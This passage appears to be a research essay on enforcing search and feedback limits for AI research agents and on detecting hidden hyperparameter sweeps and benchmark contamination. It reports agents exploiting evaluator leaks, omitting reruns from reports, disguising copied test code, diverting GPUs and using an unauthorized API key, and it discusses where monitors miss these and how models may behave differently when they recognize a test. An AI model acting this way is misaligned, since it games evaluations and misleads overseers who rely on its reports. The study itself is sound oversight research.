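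The evaluator can leak information that the agent should not have. In one of RoboPhD's benchmarks, a program decides when to rent cheap cloud machines that may disappear at any moment. During development, the autoresearch agent found that it could read the simulator's record of when machines would be available in the future. Its program then scored −85.4, beating the best legitimate program's −87.6 (higher is better). Borthwick and colleagues redesigned the interface to hide the simulator's internals.

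Leaks from pretraining are harder to prevent, because a language model that memorized parts of a public validation set can use them without querying the evaluator. Bertran and colleagues think memorization had little effect on their results, partly because the agents needed many attempts to reach their best models, but they recommend using datasets newer than the language model.

Helpers also have to share one feedback budget. For the original Ladder, Zheng proved that the error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts a participant controls. A participant who opens a new account for every submission gets a full score each time, so the Ladder gives no protection. Subagents with separate feedback budgets create a similar problem.

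Suppose the engineer's agent starts twenty subagents, each with its own ladder of 50 queries and seven improvements. If they never exchange information and the evaluator only identifies the best of their twenty final models, the bound is about 4.8 points, barely more than for one ladder. But if the lead agent reads all twenty sets of answers and uses them to design a final model, the number of possible histories multiplies, and the bound rises to about 18 points. If the whole group shared a single budget of 50 queries, the bound would stay at 4.7 points. The budget would also have to carry over between sessions for as long as the same examples are in use.

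Even a perfectly enforced budget only limits how much an agent can fit noise in a test. It doesn't reduce the error from a test that measures the wrong thing, and an agent that understands such a flaw may need just one query to exploit it. Hiding SpecBench's visible tests would have prevented Codex's lookup table, but the database with disconnected features would still have passed those tests.

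## Detecting delegated optimization and testing whether limits hold

Budgets for feedback and compute cover only metered use. If an agent has its own copy of the validation file, or finds an unmetered machine, overseers need another way to detect the extra search. The agent may not mention it in its report.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe two agents whose reports left out most or all of a search. They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training technique, and compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Both agents made little progress, then reran nearly identical training runs, which amounts to a search for a lucky result. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions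 of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol's didn't mention them at all. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's improvement. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye excluded gains from outside the task's scope and allowed for the method's slower training.

### Where a sweep leaves traces

A sweep can leave signs in the agent's code and resource use, in the evaluator's logs and in the results. Any of these signs can appear without a sweep or be absent when one has occurred.

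| Where | Sign | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A loop over settings or random seeds | A script that trains one design with 20 seeds to report the average | One call to a library function that searches internally |
| Resource use | Many processes, GPU-hours or model calls | A single large model that takes 50 GPU-hours to train | A search over pairs of stored classifiers, which takes minutes |
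| Evaluator's logs | Many queries from similar models | A nightly job that rescores the same model | Scoring on a private copy of the validation file |
| Results: held-out gap | A score that drops on unseen examples | One classifier, chosen without a search, that was lucky on the validation examples | A sweep scored on a very large validation set |
| Results: short description | A winner that nobody can reproduce from a brief summary | A sound method with too many details for the summary | A lucky configuration that takes a few words to name |

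A reviewer can find a sweep before it runs only by reading the code. Most programs contain loops, so a better clue than a loop is a line that uses scores to decide which candidate to keep. The script that averages 20 seeds has no such line. But an agent can also run one script repeatedly and choose among the results itself. In PostTrainBench, most task folders contained several versions of a training script, sometimes as many as ten, and reading one version would not reveal the others. When an agent delegates to a subagent, the only written trace may be a sentence such as "find the best settings".

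A log of the processes an agent starts can show how widely it searched. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to speed up the software that runs a language model, and a log records the servers they launch, which can show whether an agent tried several kinds of server or only one. Fixed rules, not a language model, then classify each run using this log, the run's final measurements and its transcript. However, a server that repeatedly crashes and restarts also adds many entries to the log, even though the agent isn't choosing among options.

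A budget ledger records how much computation an agent used, but not what it was for, and it omits machines outside the accounts. Network monitoring can detect some of what the ledger misses. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that firewall alerts led developers to discover an agent diverting graphics processors to unauthorized work during training.

If the limit is meant to keep the validation score reliable, the evaluator's log is the most direct evidence, since it counts uses of the validation examples. But someone has to decide which queries belong to the same project, because twenty subagents with separate accounts can look like twenty small projects. The evaluator could compare the models' predictions, since configurations from one sweep tend to make the same mistakes. However, unrelated teams that train on the same data will also produce similar models, so this check would sometimes group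 separate projects together.

### Checking for luck

The engineer could measure the held-out gap by scoring the final classifier on 1,000 fresh examples. The validation score and the fresh score both vary by chance. Even for a classifier chosen without any search, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the validation score will be more than 2 points higher about one time in eight. A single gap of that size is weak evidence of a sweep.

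A small gap is also weak evidence that no sweep took place. Bertran and colleagues ran full-score searches of up to several hundred iterations that left little held-out gap and mostly passed the short-description test, so neither check would have revealed them. Large validation sets are part of the reason, since with 50,000 examples the best of 1,000 equally good configurations would typically score only about half a point too high. Missing such a sweep does little harm if the limit exists to keep the score reliable, but it matters more if the limit exists to control how much the agent searches.

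Repeating the training with new random seeds can show that a result depended on a lucky seed, but an exploit usually works every time, so finding it takes an audit. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes Fable's attempts to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Evaluators reran Fable's solution 200 times, and an audit divided its gains into real speedups and gaming. Reruns also won't fully correct the engineer's 86%, because a retrained copy may suit the same validation examples.

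False alarms become a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose one ordinary session in fifty contains flagrant overfitting, and the short-description test performs as it did for Bertran and colleagues, catching all such cases and wrongly flagging 6 in every 64 other sessions. Out of 5,000 sessions, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 460, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

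Requiring two signs before investigating would reduce false alarms, but only if the signs don't go wrong for the same reason. For example, a script that scores one model on many subsets of the data to estimate its uncertainty contains a loop and also sends the evaluator many related queries. Someone who treated the loop and the queries as independent evidence would be too confident that the script was a sweep.

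### How PostTrainBench's judge works

Rank and colleagues use another agent to check PostTrainBench runs for contamination, meaning training on the benchmark's test material. This judge runs in Codex on the GPT-5.1 Codex model and can read the run's code. Its instructions describe the code as the work of a student who was told not to train on test data and to fine-tune only the assigned model. The judge gives separate verdicts on the data and the models.

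The instructions allow the student to look at test questions and evaluate on them, but not to train on any part of them. Using data whose overlap with the benchmark is unclear counts as a violation. The judge may report "no contamination detected" only if the arguments against contamination outweigh those for it, so a tie counts as contamination. This rule should lead the judge to miss less contamination but raise more false alarms.

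A judge that understands code can avoid some mistakes that a keyword search would make. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model for HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Its script listed more than 70 function names from the benchmark to remove matching examples from the training data. A search for benchmark names would have wrongly flagged the script.

Some contamination was obvious, as in a script with a comment about repeating the data "to overfit to GPQA", the science benchmark. Opus 4.6 made another case harder to spot by adding "_custom" to the names of copied functions while leaving their logic and tests unchanged. It also used a public dataset containing problems derived from HumanEval, and the judge could recognize this contamination only by knowing or checking where the dataset came from.

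Contamination is hardest to define when nobody copies a test question. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions the model it was training had failed, then generated training examples aimed at those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination. Engineers normally improve a model by studying its failures and writing new examples, but it is a problem here because the failures came from the test.

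The judge also checks only for what its instructions mention. Gemini 3 Pro once changed a model's configuration file so that the evaluation script would format conversations in a way that suited the model better. The agent disclosed this in its final message, but neither verdict covered it because it involved no forbidden data or forbidden model. The verdicts also don't cover the unauthorized use of an OpenAI key to generate training data.

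For the same reason, the judge wouldn't detect an ordinary sweep. PostTrainBench gives agents a script for scoring their models on the benchmark and sets no limit on its use. An agent could train many models and submit the one with the best benchmark score, and the judge, following its instructions, would treat this as permitted evaluation. To enforce an optimization limit, a judge would have to determine how many candidates the run scored and how the agent chose among them. It would often need the evaluator's log as well as the code, since a loop written for 1,000 configurations might have stopped after three.

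Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may produce both false positives and false negatives. It may also share blind spots with the agents it checks. For example, a judge closely related to GPT-5.1 Codex Max could overlook the mislabelled test questions in the function-calling dataset, although they did identify this pattern with three of the four base models.

### How hard agents try without encouragement

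An agent can stay within a limit simply because it doesn't try very hard. In PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours of the ten they were allowed. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour allowance but dropped it because agents often finished well before ten hours. Very few of those agents would have broken a 20-hour limit, but their compliance would have been almost no evidence of how they respond to limits.

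Effort varies between models and between settings of the same model. Opus 4.6 usually wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task, while GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's reasoning effort from medium to high lengthened its average run from 53 minutes to 99 and increased its score from 13.8% to 17.8%. A limit that holds in tests at the medium setting is therefore only weak evidence that it will hold at the high one.

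Most of the 63 runs without a passing result in *InferenceBench* explored very little. They used one kind of server throughout and rarely went back to an earlier approach. Successful runs may have explored more.

Agents can also search too much. *SimulCost* (2026) has language models choose settings for physics simulations, where finer simulations are more accurate but take more computation. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some stopped at the first setting that seemed to work, without checking for other problems or for settings that needed less computation. Others found an adequate setting early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although they had been told that every attempt added to the computation used. These examples don't show how common either error is.

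Small changes in the instructions can make agents optimize much more effectively. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote prompts for a second model, which produced poems, and a third model scored the poems according to hidden preferences. Claude could request only a limited number of scores. Its final results roughly doubled at every limit tested when its own prompt described the task as learnable and gave advice on searching, and the setup handed unfinished work to a new agent. For GPT-5.5, a short note that high scores were possible raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalized scale.

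The prompt alone led the agents to use each score better, partly by thinking longer about it, but not to request more scores. A log of evaluations would therefore have shown no increase in search even though the agents were optimizing more successfully.

Forcing agents to use their whole budget worked less well. When the setup withheld the final evaluation until they had used 95% of their scoring budget, agents used up the remainder by rescoring the same prompts in large batches. When repeatedly told to work harder, most agents eventually said they had run out of ideas, with more than half the budget left on average. The amount of budget an agent uses therefore doesn't prove that it searched seriously or that a limit is working.

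In Owen and Bye's experiment, both models had thousands of GPU-hours available but no successful idea, and they turned to rerunning their experiments, hoping to get a better score by chance. An agent that respects a limit on easy tasks may not respect it when honest work isn't raising the score.

### A proposed test

A test of an optimization limit should distinguish obeying the limit from not trying hard. One proposal is to give many copies of an agent the engineer's classifier task and vary whether the instructions state the limit and whether the agent has tools for delegation, which creates four groups, or arms.

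Without tools, the agent chooses settings one configuration at a time, and the evaluator trains and scores each one. With tools, the agent can also write scripts and start subagents that send configurations to the evaluator. In every arm, only the evaluator has the validation examples, and it counts each configuration it scores, whether the agent, a script or a subagent submitted it.

The limit should explicitly cover delegated work, for example "score at most five configurations, including any scored by scripts or subagents". If the limit is only "five attempts", an agent that runs a sweep may have misread the rule instead of disobeying it. Apart from the sentence stating the limit, the instructions should be identical in all arms, because Vaid's experiments showed that one sentence about how scoring worked could greatly increase cheating.

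The main result would be the share of runs that score more than five configurations. The evaluator can record this share even when nobody stated a limit. The numbers below are invented to show three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | No limit, no tools | No limit, tools | Limit, no tools | Limit, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit works | 80% | 90% | 3% | 3% |
| The limit fails when the agent can delegate | 80% | 90% | 3% | 50% |
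| The agent isn't trying | 5% | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The top and bottom rows are identical in the two columns with a limit. A test that only ran agents with a stated limit could therefore mistake an agent that searches little anyway for one that follows the limit. The arms without a limit show how much the agent would otherwise search.

If those arms show little search, the testers should repeat the experiment with more encouragement, such as telling the agent that a high score is reachable. They shouldn't tell it to do whatever it takes, because that could sound like permission to ignore the limit. They should also check that the tools work, because a broken sweep tool could make an agent look restrained. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar problem in a pilot experiment run by GPT-6 Astra. The token budget was too small, so 22% of the runs returned no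 answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a finding about the models.

Besides the number of evaluations, the test should record total compute and the held-out gap. Compute would reveal a large search that sent only a few candidates to the evaluator. The held-out gap would help reveal scoring on a hidden copy of the validation data. If all configurations are equally good, as in the original example, choosing the best of five produces an average gap of about 1.4 points, and choosing the best of 1,000 produces an average gap of about 4 points. One run is too noisy to separate these reliably, but an average over 60 runs is enough if each run uses newly drawn validation examples and a large held-out set. An average gap near 4 points, with only five evaluations recorded per run, would suggest that some evaluations were not counted.

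The number of runs depends on how small a difference the testers want to detect. For violation rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, an approximate number of runs per arm is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 10% and 30%, the formula gives about 59, so each arm needs roughly 60 runs and the four arms need 240 in total. Distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 196 runs per arm.

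Imperfect detection also increases the number of runs needed. If the testers rely on a sign that misses half of all violations, rates of 10% and 30% look like 5% and 15%, and each arm needs about 137 runs. Counting at the evaluator avoids this problem if all scoring goes through the evaluator.

Even if none of 60 runs breaks the rule, the true violation rate could still be almost 5% (at 95% confidence). Runs of one classifier task also show only how the agent behaves on that task, so the testers should include others, especially ones where honest work rarely reaches the target.

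At three minutes per configuration, running 60 real sweeps of 1,000 configurations would take 3,000 GPU-hours. The testers could instead train 2,000 configurations once, in 100 GPU-hours, and have the evaluator return the stored results. They would still count the hours that training would have taken toward each run's total. But the agent could notice that training finishes instantly and infer that the task is artificial.

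### When a model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may follow the limit more carefully than it would in ordinary work. Suppose it would break the limit in a share $v$ of ordinary sessions, recognizes a share $r$ of the tests, and always obeys when it does. If recognition is unrelated to whether it would have broken the limit, the measured violation rate is

$$(1-r)\,v$$

If the true rate of the behavior is 30%, but the agent recognizes two-thirds of the tests and never shows the behavior in those, the measured rate is 10%. More runs would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

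A request to improve a spam filter looks like routine work, but adding an explicit rule about scripts and subagents might suggest to the agent that somebody is checking for sweeps. Violations could then fall partly because the agent obeys the rule and partly because it recognizes the test, and the four-arm comparison wouldn't separate these two causes.

Testers can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare the violation rate in runs with and without them. But a model might recognize a test without mentioning it. Testers can also make the task look more realistic, for instance by using messier files and normal training times. If violations become more common as realism increases, the original test probably underestimated the violation rate. An unchanged rate is mildly reassuring, though the model might have recognized every version as a test.

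A stronger check would use ordinary work. A company whose agents handle thousands of routine modelling jobs could add the limit to a randomly chosen half of them and have the evaluator count configurations in every job. The agents would have no artificial task to recognize, although the wording of the limit could still stand out. The company could safely omit the limit only from jobs where an unrestricted sweep would do little harm, so it would learn less about the jobs where the limit matters most.
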